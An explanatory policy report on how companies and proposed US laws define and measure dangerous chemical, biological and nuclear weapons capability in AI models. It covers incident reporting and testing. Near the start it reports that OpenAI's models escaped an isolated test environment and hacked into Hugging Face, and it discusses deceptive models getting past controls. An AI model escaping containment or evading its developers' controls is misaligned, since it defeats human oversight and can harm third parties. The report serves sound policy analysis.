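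From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymized totals for the incidents it has reviewed. The law doesn't require the report to cover developers' summaries of risk from internal use, so outsiders may still not know whether any developer has told the state about a weapons capability.

The best-known test of the incident rules in their first year came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. SB 53 covers loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so that category would not apply to a break-in that hurt nobody. The category for deceptive models might apply, depending on how the models got past OpenAI's controls and what behavior the test was designed to provoke.

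Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the law's bar for reportable incidents as high. On September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to extend the reporting duty to more losses of control, including hacks like this one. In August, OpenAI had called for an amendment requiring developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

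California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also investigating, and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the start of October while monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state laws, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the company on November 16. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices.

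Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the alleged practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) does not mention SB 53. If the suit rests entirely on other laws, it will reveal little about whether courts will enforce SB 53's reporting duties or the thresholds that companies set for themselves.

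On November 18, Newsom released recommendations for California to set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout a model's training and use, and expand incident reporting, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Baseline standards could replace the weapons thresholds that each company now chooses for itself, but legislators would first have to write the standards into law.

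## How do AI companies define dangerous levels of weapons capability?

A state that wanted common weapons thresholds could start from the definitions that AI companies have already written. Anthropic and OpenAI both single out models that could help a person with modest training make a known chemical or biological weapon, or help a team of experts make a new one. But companies differ on how much help a model must give, what they compare that help with, and how much harm the weapon would have to cause.

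### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has a lower level for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and a higher one for new ones (CB-2). Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use known weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The policy doesn't use these labels, but *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's terms, gives the same definition for CB-1.

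Under Anthropic's definition, a model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare specialist whom a team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon. The weapon must be able to cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. The team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, and there might be only hundreds of suitable specialists in the world. The baseline for comparison is a world with no AI models better than the best of 2023.

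OpenAI calls its levels High and Critical. A model reaches High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. It compares the model's help with what novices could do with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out.

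A model is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. It is also Critical if, once connected to laboratory tools, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis process for a regulated or new biological threat by itself. A law that measured only uplift would miss the second case, because the model isn't helping a person.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main safety policy, requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases a model it rates High. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

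### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' policies as of December 2025. Google DeepMind then had one level for weapons misuse, which a model reached if it gave people with low to medium resources enough uplift, in chosen attack scenarios, to add to expected harm "at severe scale". Expected harm is the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do. To apply the definition strictly, Google would have to estimate both how many people might attempt an attack and how much the model would help them.

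Meta listed outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as small groups with little skill obtaining known weapons, or skilled groups developing new biological ones. A model was at the critical level if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could lead to one of these outcomes. A model might therefore not reach that level if a group could get the same help from another source.

xAI relied more on test scores. Its August 2025 framework set a condition for release: a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. That measures how well the safeguards work, so a very capable model could pass by refusing reliably.

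| Level | Person helped | Weapon | Amount of help | Scale of harm | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | Someone with a basic technical background | Known chemical or biological | "Significantly help" | Serious potential for catastrophe | Not stated |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Well-resourced team with some expertise | New chemical or biological | Replaces a world-leading specialist | COVID-19 or worse | Best AI models of 2023 |
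| OpenAI High | Novice with a basic relevant background | Known chemical or biological | "Meaningful" help that enables success | Not stated in the level | Tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI Critical | Expert, or nobody | New threat; also regulated biological threats if the model works alone | Enables development, or does all the work | "Highly dangerous" for new threats | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind level 1 | Someone with low to medium resources | Any CBRN weapon | Enough to raise expected harm | "Severe" | No generative AI |
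| Meta critical | Low-skilled to highly skilled groups, depending on the outcome | Known or new chemical or biological | "Uniquely" enables a scenario | Catastrophic | Not stated |

### Where the definitions part

The companies disagree most about experts working on known weapons. If a model would save a trained team a year of work on a weapon that other countries have already built, it would meet neither CB-1, because the team is too skilled, nor CB-2, because the weapon already exists. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on how the company meets Californian and European law, puts minor uplift to experts in its lowest tier. Meta's list included skilled groups producing weapons equivalent to known ones, and Microsoft rated some help to an expert with a known weapon as a medium risk.

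The definitions also differ in the scale of harm they require. California's law counts a disaster that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, while COVID-19 has killed more than seven million by official counts. If a model helped a well-funded team design a new weapon able to kill 10,000 people, the danger would far exceed California's minimum but wouldn't meet Anthropic's definition of CB-2. Anthropic acknowledges that its policy uses "catastrophic risk" differently from the statutes, and says it handles legal definitions in separate compliance documents.

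Companies also define similar terms differently. OpenAI's "novice" has some relevant training, whereas Microsoft would class a person with a science education as medium-skilled. Both companies would rate a model High if it substantially helped such a person with a known weapon, but Microsoft also had a Critical level for models that made such weapons much easier for low-skilled people to develop. A statute that required reports on "critical" models would therefore set a different test for each company.

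The state laws don't define "expert-level assistance," but one of OpenAI's examples fits the reading that it means help as good as an expert's. For Tier 2, which has the same wording as High, OpenAI describes information similar to what a person would get by talking directly to subject-matter experts.

### Radiological and nuclear weapons

Anthropic's previous levels, CBRN-3 and CBRN-4, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but its current levels cover only chemical and biological ones. OpenAI uses the heading "CBRN" in its governance framework, but the definitions of its two upper tiers mention only biological and chemical threats. Google's level and Microsoft's both included all four types of weapon.

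OpenAI explains the omission by noting that the knowledge needed to build a working nuclear weapon is extensive and classified, and that a builder also needs fissile material and specialized equipment. It concludes that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting, and says it will keep developing threat models with national security officials.

Those reasons are persuasive for nuclear weapons but much less so for radiological ones, which need no nuclear explosion. The study by Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, which a law that copied Anthropic's or OpenAI's levels would leave out. For nuclear weapons, a government could copy Google's or Microsoft's definition, but it would have to do much of the testing itself.

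### Which models have crossed

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3. The company said it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed CBRN-3, the level at which a model can help people with basic technical backgrounds develop weapons. It had ruled this out for every earlier model. Anthropic had not concluded that Claude Opus 4 had crossed CBRN-3, and it ruled out the next level up.

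OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. It treated the product as having High capability in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The findings on the lower level became firmer in 2026. According to *CB Threat Models*, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1 and could save even experts substantial time. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but had not crossed CB-2. The doubt Anthropic expressed in September, the month it released Claude Opus 5.5, was about meaningful help to a sophisticated user. That is a lower bar than replacing a world-leading specialist, so the doubt doesn't imply that any of its current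 models has crossed CB-2.

OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organizations, on October 30, 2026, and classed it as High but not Critical. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that it has the same parameters as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model, but refuses fewer requests. After OpenAI adjusted the scores for refusals, the model passed the indicative threshold for High on three of four tests.

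If a law required reports at the lower level, officials might now receive one for almost every leading model from these two companies. The first report would have been valuable, but later ones would add little unless they described what had changed. New warnings would have to come from the upper level. It is harder to test whether a model meets that level's definition, and neither company has yet reported that a model has reached it in biology or chemistry.

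### "Cannot rule out" as a decision rule

Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT agent, because neither company could show that its model was below the threshold. Under this "cannot rule out" rule, a company treats a model as having crossed the threshold when the evidence is uncertain, rather than treating it as safe until there is proof of danger.

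The rule suits tests that are better at showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability than at showing that it has one. A model that fails questions on basic biology is very unlikely to guide a novice to a weapon, but one that passes may still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory. OpenAI makes this point about its own tests, and says it has treated models as crossing a threshold without direct evidence that they had. As models begin to pass every test, a company runs out of ways to show that they lack dangerous capabilities.

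A law could give officials earlier warning by requiring companies to report a dangerous capability as soon as they cannot rule it out, rather than once they confirm it. In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. It confirmed the finding on September 1 in *Path to Astra*, after gathering more evidence. Under such a law, officials would have had more than three weeks' extra warning.

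OpenAI does not say how unlikely it must be that a model has crossed the threshold before experts can rule it out. If its experts thought there was a 5 percent chance, some might say they had ruled it out and others might not. A notice under this rule is also hard to interpret, since it could mean that testers found something alarming or only that their tests had become too easy.

### How outsiders rate the definitions

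*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent (Cohere) to 34 percent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 percent.

All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, usually because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would score 54 percent overall, but only 39 percent on analyzing and evaluating risk, the part that includes thresholds. Companies could therefore improve a lot by copying one another, though less in this area than in others.

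Stelling and colleagues scored what each document commits a company to do, not how carefully the company tests its models in practice. They acknowledge that scoring involves judgment, and their standard is demanding for such a young field. They rated the frameworks before Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, so Anthropic's score of 34 percent does not apply to the current versions of CB-1 and CB-2.

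The paper *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the High level could mean enabling 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. Among 100,000 people with the right background, that would be either 10 potential attackers or 100,000. Anthropic's "significantly help" is vague in the same way. CB-2 is more precise about the team and the harm, but experts would still have to judge whether a model can replace a specialist.

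### How the levels have changed

OpenAI has changed the names and scope of its levels several times. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, graded CBRN risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical. OpenAI rated its o1-preview model Medium in September 2024 because it could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats. In April 2025, the company dropped Low and Medium and narrowed the category to biology and chemistry. If a 2024 law had required a report at Medium, the level that triggered the report would have been gone from OpenAI's policy seven months after o1-preview reached it.

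In May 2026, OpenAI reused the definitions of High and Critical as Tiers 2 and 3 of its governance framework. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* on August 18 that the company was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Some changes altered the standard of evidence. In October 2024, the company stopped specifying tests in advance because its best tests changed too often. It instead required a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Under the current version, Anthropic discusses whether it believes it has crossed a threshold. A company could believe it had not crossed a threshold even if it could not make the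 positive case.

Anthropic revised its CB-2 threshold on May 26, 2026, and called the change a clarification. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old description focused on assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new one requires the model to replace world-leading expertise from start to finish, which is a higher bar for the amount of help. Two weeks later, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced actors but had not crossed the threshold. That conclusion would have been harder to defend under the old wording, although it would also have depended on the weapons involved.

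That sequence doesn't prove that Anthropic moved the threshold to avoid crossing it, because the company may have found that the old text covered help it considered less dangerous. Anthropic (2026) publishes old versions of its policy, with marked-up changes for some, including this one, so outsiders can see what it altered. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, and that without such records outsiders struggle to tell a weaker commitment from a sensible update.

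### Borrowing the levels for a law

Lawmakers have already borrowed from the companies' frameworks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for the Californian, New York and European rules. Borrowing makes sense because the companies employ people who know both the models and the weapons risks, and they have revised their definitions based on several years of testing. A duty based on a company's existing levels would also cost it less, because it already tests against them.

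Letting a company define its own reporting threshold is risky because the company can then change its legal duty by editing its policy. The company also applies the definition. At Anthropic, for example, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final judgment on whether a risk assessment is adequate. If crossing the threshold led to reports, inspections or bad publicity, the company would have a reason to raise it or describe it more vaguely. A careful company with a low threshold would report more often than a careless one with a high threshold, and could therefore look more dangerous.

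A legislature could avoid some of these problems by copying a definition into the statute, so that the company's later edits had no legal effect. It would have to specify what the companies leave open, such as the share of novices who must succeed and how sure a developer must be that a model has not crossed the threshold. It would also need someone other than the developer to check the developer's conclusion. Anthropic recommends that outside bodies decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is good enough.

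## How could a law define the capability that triggers a report?

Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act has its own definition of a dangerous model rather than one copied from a company. The bill, which Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the US House of Representatives on June 25, 2026, would give a developer seven days to tell the Commerce Department about a model that could help people get weapons.

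The bill has two thresholds. The first determines who must report. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of Commerce would set "capability or other thresholds" to identify models and developers that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. The second, a clause about weapons, determines what those developers must report.

Deciding which models to cover could become circular, because the Secretary must give particular weight to dangerous capabilities, but officials might need a report to learn that a model has them. The words "or other" could let Commerce avoid this by using training compute to decide which models are covered and considering capability only under the weapons clause.

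### The weapons clause, phrase by phrase

The clause begins with "capabilities that could materially enable or accelerate" a weapon. "Could" means that a model can meet the definition even if nobody has misused it. "Enable" covers helping someone do what they otherwise couldn't, and "accelerate" covers helping them do it sooner. "Materially" rules out trivial help, but the bill doesn't specify how much help counts. If a model saved a month on a two-year project, companies might disagree about whether that was material.

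The clause covers help with the "development, acquisition, or use" of a weapon, which is broader than "creation or release" in the state laws. A model that helped someone buy a stolen weapon could qualify even if it couldn't help them make one. The clause also adds explosives to the four CBRN types. Explosives are far more common than the other weapons, and the clause sets no minimum number of casualties, so Commerce would need to explain when help with an ordinary bomb is serious enough to report.

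The model must do this "by providing uplift to actors", but the bill defines neither uplift nor the baseline for measuring it. The phrase also implies that the model is helping a person, so it fits poorly with a model that does the work itself using automated laboratory equipment, a case that OpenAI's Critical level explicitly covers.

The hardest clause to interpret describes the actors, who "would not otherwise possess such capabilities at a scale, speed, or level of sophistication" that could pose serious risks. A narrow reading covers only people who could not make the weapon without the model. A broader reading also covers experts who could make it, but more slowly. Suppose a trained team would need three years alone and one year with the model. Without the model, the team has the capability, but not at that speed. The word "accelerate" favors the broader reading, because a model can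 only accelerate work that people could already do. The difference matters because neither of Anthropic's two levels covers expert teams working on known weapons.

A developer must report when it "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable activity "has occurred". Reasonable belief requires less than proof but more than an inability to rule something out, so a company in Anthropic's position with Claude Opus 4 could argue that it had nothing to report. The word "occurred" also suits an event such as a theft better than a capability, which a model may have had for months before anyone tested for it. Drafters could avoid this problem by starting the seven-day reporting period when a test produces a specified result.

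Results from controlled tests appear to count under the weapons clause of Moran's bill. The bill's category for models that evade human control excludes behavior that appears only because a test was designed to provoke it, but the weapons clause has no such exclusion. A developer could therefore owe a report before anyone outside the company had used the model.

### What the report would contain

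A developer would have to describe the capability, when it discovered it, and what it knows or suspects about the implications for national security or public safety. Where relevant, the report would also cover suspected attackers and failures of safeguards. These items are better suited to reporting a break-in than a test result. An official who read that a model "doubles novices' success" would also need to know what the novices attempted, what the comparison group had to work with, and whether the safeguards were on. The Secretary can add required items, and these details would be the obvious additions.

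Developers could file a report with incomplete facts and send more later, but they would have to report faster if the risk was imminent. The Secretary would then inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours if the risk was imminent or ongoing, and within 30 days otherwise.

The maximum penalty is $2 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so filing a report ten days late could cost a company up to $20 million. The Secretary would have to consider the seriousness of the violation and any good-faith effort to comply. The bill also restricts how governments can use a report against the company that filed it.

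### Bills based on risk or government review

The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would base reporting on risk and incidents. Its definition of catastrophic risk sets the same minimum harm as the state laws, but replaces their phrase "expert-level assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available". A regulator would have to ask whether the help was publicly available, rather than how expert it was. Poor advice can also be unavailable to the public, so much would depend on whether the model would "materially contribute" to a disaster.

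Developers would have to report certain incidents within 72 hours, including harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and theft of its parameters, but discovering a weapons capability is not one of them. Theft would count even if nobody was hurt, which is stricter than California's rule. Large developers would also send the Commerce Department summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

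The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a capability trigger in its rules for licensed outside evaluators. An evaluator would have seven days to report if new information or "emergent model capabilities" meant that a company's precautions were no longer adequate. The seven days would start when the evaluator reached that conclusion, not when the company got its test result. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need such an evaluator.

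Anthropic's draft bill also relies on outside evaluators, who would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to tell the Commerce Department about an "imminent enumerated risk", according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The government could block a model only if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control, which leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The word "imminent" could also exclude grave dangers that a test reveals, because someone who gets help with a biological weapon today might need a year to make it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

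The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, 2026, relies on government review. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to every covered model before its first release and before releasing a substantially modified version. They would also have to share information about their safety tests. The agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for capabilities that could assist with chemical, biological or radiological weapons or enable serious cyber threats. Companies would generally have to follow its recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline.

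Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also favor government assessment. Their bill, S. 2938, would create a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that they pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

With mandatory review, a company doesn't have to decide whether its model is dangerous before it contacts the government. But the officials who review the model still need a standard for deciding what to recommend.

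| Proposal | Main basis | How officials would learn of a weapons capability | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Capability and incidents | The developer reports within seven days of knowing or reasonably believing that the model has it | Introduced June 25, 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Risk and incidents | From the developer's report at release, or earlier from an outside evaluator | Introduced July 2026; 11 co-sponsors by November 18 |
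| Anthropic's draft | Risk and incidents | An outside evaluator reports an imminent risk within 72 hours | Private draft, which Anthropic confirmed on October 16, 2026 |
| American AI Security Act | Government review | The NSA examines the model before release | Introduced November 10, 2026; before two House committees |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Government review | A federal program assesses and monitors AI systems | Introduced in 2025; sponsors sought a vote in September 2026 |

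None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with Democrat Lori Trahan and four other cosponsors, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). By mid-November, Crowell & Moring counted 11 cosponsors. But any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

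Democrats will then control both chambers. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (December 4, 2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law. Another bill may focus more on weapons. In September, Senator Amy Klobuchar was working on a bill about nuclear and biological threats that AI makes possible, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, also hoped to advance it.

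### Four ways to define the level

A law can use a verbal standard, a list of tasks, a measured ratio or an estimate of expected harm to define the level of capability that triggers a report. The example rules below are invented.

A law could describe the capability in words: "A developer must report a model that could materially help a person with basic scientific training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon."

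Moran's weapons clause is of this type. It covers methods of attack that the drafters never thought of, but it fails when honest companies disagree about what the words mean. If a model helped 5 more novices in every 100 to succeed, one company might report it while another waited for a gain of 30. The government would also struggle to fine the second company, because the law set no threshold.

A law could define the capability with a list of tasks, for example: "A developer must report a model that completes at least 8 of the 10 weapons-related tasks on the Commerce Department's list."

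With a list of ten tasks, companies would know exactly what to test, and officials could repeat the tests. But a group stuck on one step needs help only with that step. A model that completed that task but failed the other nine would not trigger a report, though it might be the most dangerous model for that group. Publishing the list would also show attackers which steps the government considers difficult and let developers train their models for those particular tests. If the government kept the list secret, companies without cleared staff could not run the tests themselves.

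A law could define the capability by a **measured uplift ratio**: "A developer must report a model if novices using it succeed at a specified laboratory task at least twice as often as novices using only internet search."

This rule measures what lawmakers care about, but a ratio can give strange results. A rise from 1 success in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 would require a report, while a rise from 45 percent to 80 percent would not. If nobody in the comparison group succeeded, the ratio would be undefined, even if the model enabled 15 percent of its users to succeed.

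A threshold of 10 percentage points would handle all three cases more sensibly. But a small gain spread over many people would not trigger a report. If a million people with the right background used a model that raised their success rate from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, another thousand of them would succeed.

A law could define the capability by **estimated expected harm**. For example, it could say, "A developer must report a model if releasing it would add more than 50 expected deaths a year from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks."

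In theory this is the most logical measure. A developer could calculate it as:

added deaths per year = attempts per year × increase in chance of success × deaths per successful attack

Suppose 20 groups a year would attempt an attack, the model would raise each group's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, and a successful attack would kill 5,000 people. The model would add 100 expected deaths a year, so the developer would have to report it. If only 2 groups would attempt an attack, the model would add 10 expected deaths a year, and the developer would not have to report it. The developer has no reliable way to know the number of groups, and intelligence agencies may not know it either. A developer that preferred not to report could choose a low estimate that nobody could disprove.

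The FRONTIER Act contains a test of this kind, but uses it to judge precautions rather than to trigger reports. A company's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The test could therefore allow a more useful model to carry more risk. An evaluator might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic, and two competent evaluators could easily disagree.

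A statute could describe the capability in words, and regulations could list test results that create a presumption that a model has it. Developers would also have to report a model if they had other good reasons to think it had the capability. Companies would get a clear line for the cases that officials had anticipated, and the law would still apply to the others. The EU already does something similar when it uses a model's training compute to presume that the model has high-impact capabilities.

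### Information that is already public

Like the state laws, the FRONTIER Act excludes information that people can find in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The risk from a model that only repeats a textbook therefore doesn't count.

The exclusion is harder to apply when a model combines public facts. Suppose a model collected details from 40 scientific papers and arranged them into a plan suited to one user's equipment and experience. Nobody could have looked up that plan, even though every fact in it would be public. Comparing the whole answer with public sources makes more sense than checking each fact separately, because a novice may be unable to assemble the facts without help.

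The words "other than a foundation model" prevent one developer's release from excusing other developers from reporting. If existing models counted as public sources, a company could put a dangerous model online for free, and later developers could then claim that their equally capable models revealed nothing new. The drawback is that officials would keep getting reports about models that add little to what people can already download.

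People also post text written by AI models on ordinary websites. A developer could argue that such a page is a public source, not a foundation model. The exclusion would then expand as people posted more model output. A statute could prevent this by counting only information that was public before a fixed date. OpenAI similarly compares its models with the tools available in 2021.

The FRONTIER Act also treats public availability inconsistently. Its exclusion for public information doesn't count other foundation models as sources, but its main definition covers only "assistance that is not publicly available" and doesn't exclude models as sources. A developer could argue that help is publicly available if anyone can download a model that gives the same help. Congress could settle the point by adding "from a source other than a foundation model" to the main definition.

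Moran's bill has no exclusion for public information. The words "would not otherwise possess such capabilities" partly serve the same purpose, because someone who can learn at the library how to make a weapon already has the capability. But those words don't prevent a developer from counting existing AI models among the things a person would otherwise have. In the earlier invented planning test, the developer could claim that its gain was the 3 points over last year's model, not the 15 over internet search, and that it had nothing to report. Leaving out the exclusion could therefore reduce the number of reports, even though it might seem likely to increase it.

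### Safeguards on or off

A model may be able to help develop a weapon but refuse to. So a law has to specify whether developers should assess the model with its safeguards on, as users will encounter it, or without them.

Judging a model without its safeguards gives earlier and more dependable warning. Users sometimes find ways around refusals, and thieves who copied a model's parameters could retrain it to stop refusing. For a model that anyone can download, safeguards should count for very little, because any skilled user can remove them. If a law judged models with safeguards on, a company that got an alarming test result could add a filter the next day and never report the result.

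The drawback of a trigger based on what a model can do without safeguards is that a company gets no credit for good protection. Officials could also receive many similar reports about models that ordinary users can't easily misuse.

A model's test result without safeguards should trigger the report, because the government needs to know what would happen if the safeguards failed. The report should also give the result with safeguards on, which officials could use to decide whether to do anything more.

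Moran's bill doesn't specify which version counts, but its structure suggests that the weapons clause applies regardless of safeguards. Its separate clause on near misses requires a report only if something other than the developer's safeguards prevented the harm, and the weapons clause has no such exception for safeguards. Commerce could clarify this in its regulations.

Safeguards count under the FRONTIER Act because they reduce risk. But the Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. Refusals make deployment safer without making a stolen copy any safer, so a company with excellent filters and weak security might still pose a catastrophic risk.

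### One model under three bills

Suppose all three House bills were law and covered the same very large developer. On March 1, the developer finishes testing a new model with its safeguards off. Of 100 novices with internet search, 10 complete a laboratory task relevant to a biological weapon, compared with 20 of 100 novices who also have the model. The version the developer plans to release on June 1 refuses all requests for help with such tasks.

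Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, the developer would probably have to report by March 8. The model doubled the success rate of people who mostly failed without it, and the refusals probably don't matter. The developer's best argument would be that completing one laboratory task is far from building a weapon, so the result doesn't show that the model could "materially enable" one. That argument is stronger if the task is easy, and stronger still if novices fail at later steps. The bill doesn't specify how many steps a test must cover, so the developer and the government could each make a reasonable case.

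Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would not have to file a 72-hour report on the test, because nobody has suffered harm, stolen the model or lost control of it. The company's next summary of risks from internal use might mention the result if employees were using the version without safeguards. Otherwise, Commerce might first learn of it on June 1, when the company would have to publish its risk assessments and their results. The company could redact the sensitive parts, but it would have to send Commerce the full text, a step California does not require. An outside evaluator could warn about the result sooner, but might decide that the refusals made the company's precautions adequate.

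Under the American AI Security Act, the developer would have to submit the model because it was covered and about to be released, not because of the doubling. To keep its June 1 release date, it would need to give the NSA access by about May 2, or by about April 2 if it expected an extension. The agency would then see the company's test results and could run its own tests. If the company decided to use the model only internally, there would be no release to start the review.

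The government would therefore learn of the same result after a week, one or two months, or three months. Only under Moran's bill would the result itself trigger a report, and that bill's threshold also leaves the most room for argument.

### Can regulators supply the missing definitions?

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published by the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects in detail to writing laws around measurements that don't exist yet. She was criticizing OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law, but her argument also applies to these bills. She points out that even CBRN capability has no agreed method of evaluation. If a law depends on such methods, companies can't carry out its duties until someone has done years of preparatory work.

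Khan compares the problem with defining a reportable incident under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which requires organizations such as power companies to report serious cyberattacks. That definition was still unsettled in June 2026, four years after Congress passed the act. The comparison is worrying because a cyberattack is usually easier to recognize than a capability. An operator can often see that attackers have shut down its computers, but a developer may need a long experiment to find out how much its model helps novices.

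Congress rarely writes technical details into statutes and can leave them to regulators. Moran's bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to set the bill's coverage thresholds, after consulting developers, academics and national security experts. The rules would have to describe clearly what companies must report. The FRONTIER Act would also give Commerce 180 days to set minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks. Commerce would normally have to publish its proposed rules and consider public comments, so outsiders could find mistakes before the rules took effect.

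This reply is convincing for definitions that only require a decision. Commerce could define a novice as someone who has taken one college biology course, and the baseline as internet search without AI. Other choices might be just as good, but companies could work with any clear one. But regulations can't make an unreliable test reliable, and 180 days is a short time to develop a better one.

A delay would also do more harm under some bills than others. Under Moran's bill, developers would have no duty to report until Commerce had decided which models to cover. If the rules took four years, as with the cyber law, there might be no reports until then. The FRONTIER Act defines reportable incidents in the statute, so its reporting duty could start once Commerce had set up a way to receive the reports.

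Congress could reduce the damage from a delay by including temporary thresholds, as President Biden did in his 2023 order. Moran's bill could cover every model trained with more than 10^26 operations until Commerce chose a better threshold. It could also require a company to report when a model crossed the company's own published weapons threshold. Those thresholds differ between companies and some are vague, but California already requires large developers to publish them.

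Temporary thresholds would matter more if a federal law replaced the state laws. OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's draft would both override some state rules on AI safety. Khan warns that if Congress overrode state rules before the federal definitions and tests were ready, the state duties would end before anything could replace them.

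## How is an AI model's help with weapons measured?

Most of what developers know about a model's help with weapons comes from four kinds of test: exam questions, tasks on a computer, probing by experts, and trials that compare people who have the model with people who don't. Each kind is more realistic than the one before and usually costs more. METR (2026), a US non-profit that evaluates AI models and helped with the largest laboratory trial so far, puts that trial's cost at $1.9 million. Two sets of test problems cost about $0.4 million and $2.9 million, but developers can reuse a set on every new model, while each new trial needs new people.

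### Question benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a fixed way of scoring the answers. The best-known one for biological weapons is the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 279 questions. According to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks dangerous AI capabilities, each question describes a laboratory experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The questions cover practical laboratory knowledge that is hard to find on the web, but leave out openly hazardous material.

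To get a question right, a test taker has to pick out every correct statement from a list of 4 to 10, and no incorrect ones. Someone who judged each statement correctly 74 percent of the time would get only 22 percent of five-statement questions right (0.74^5 = 0.22). Expert virologists scored about 22 percent, with 15 to 30 minutes per question and any help they liked except language models and colleagues.

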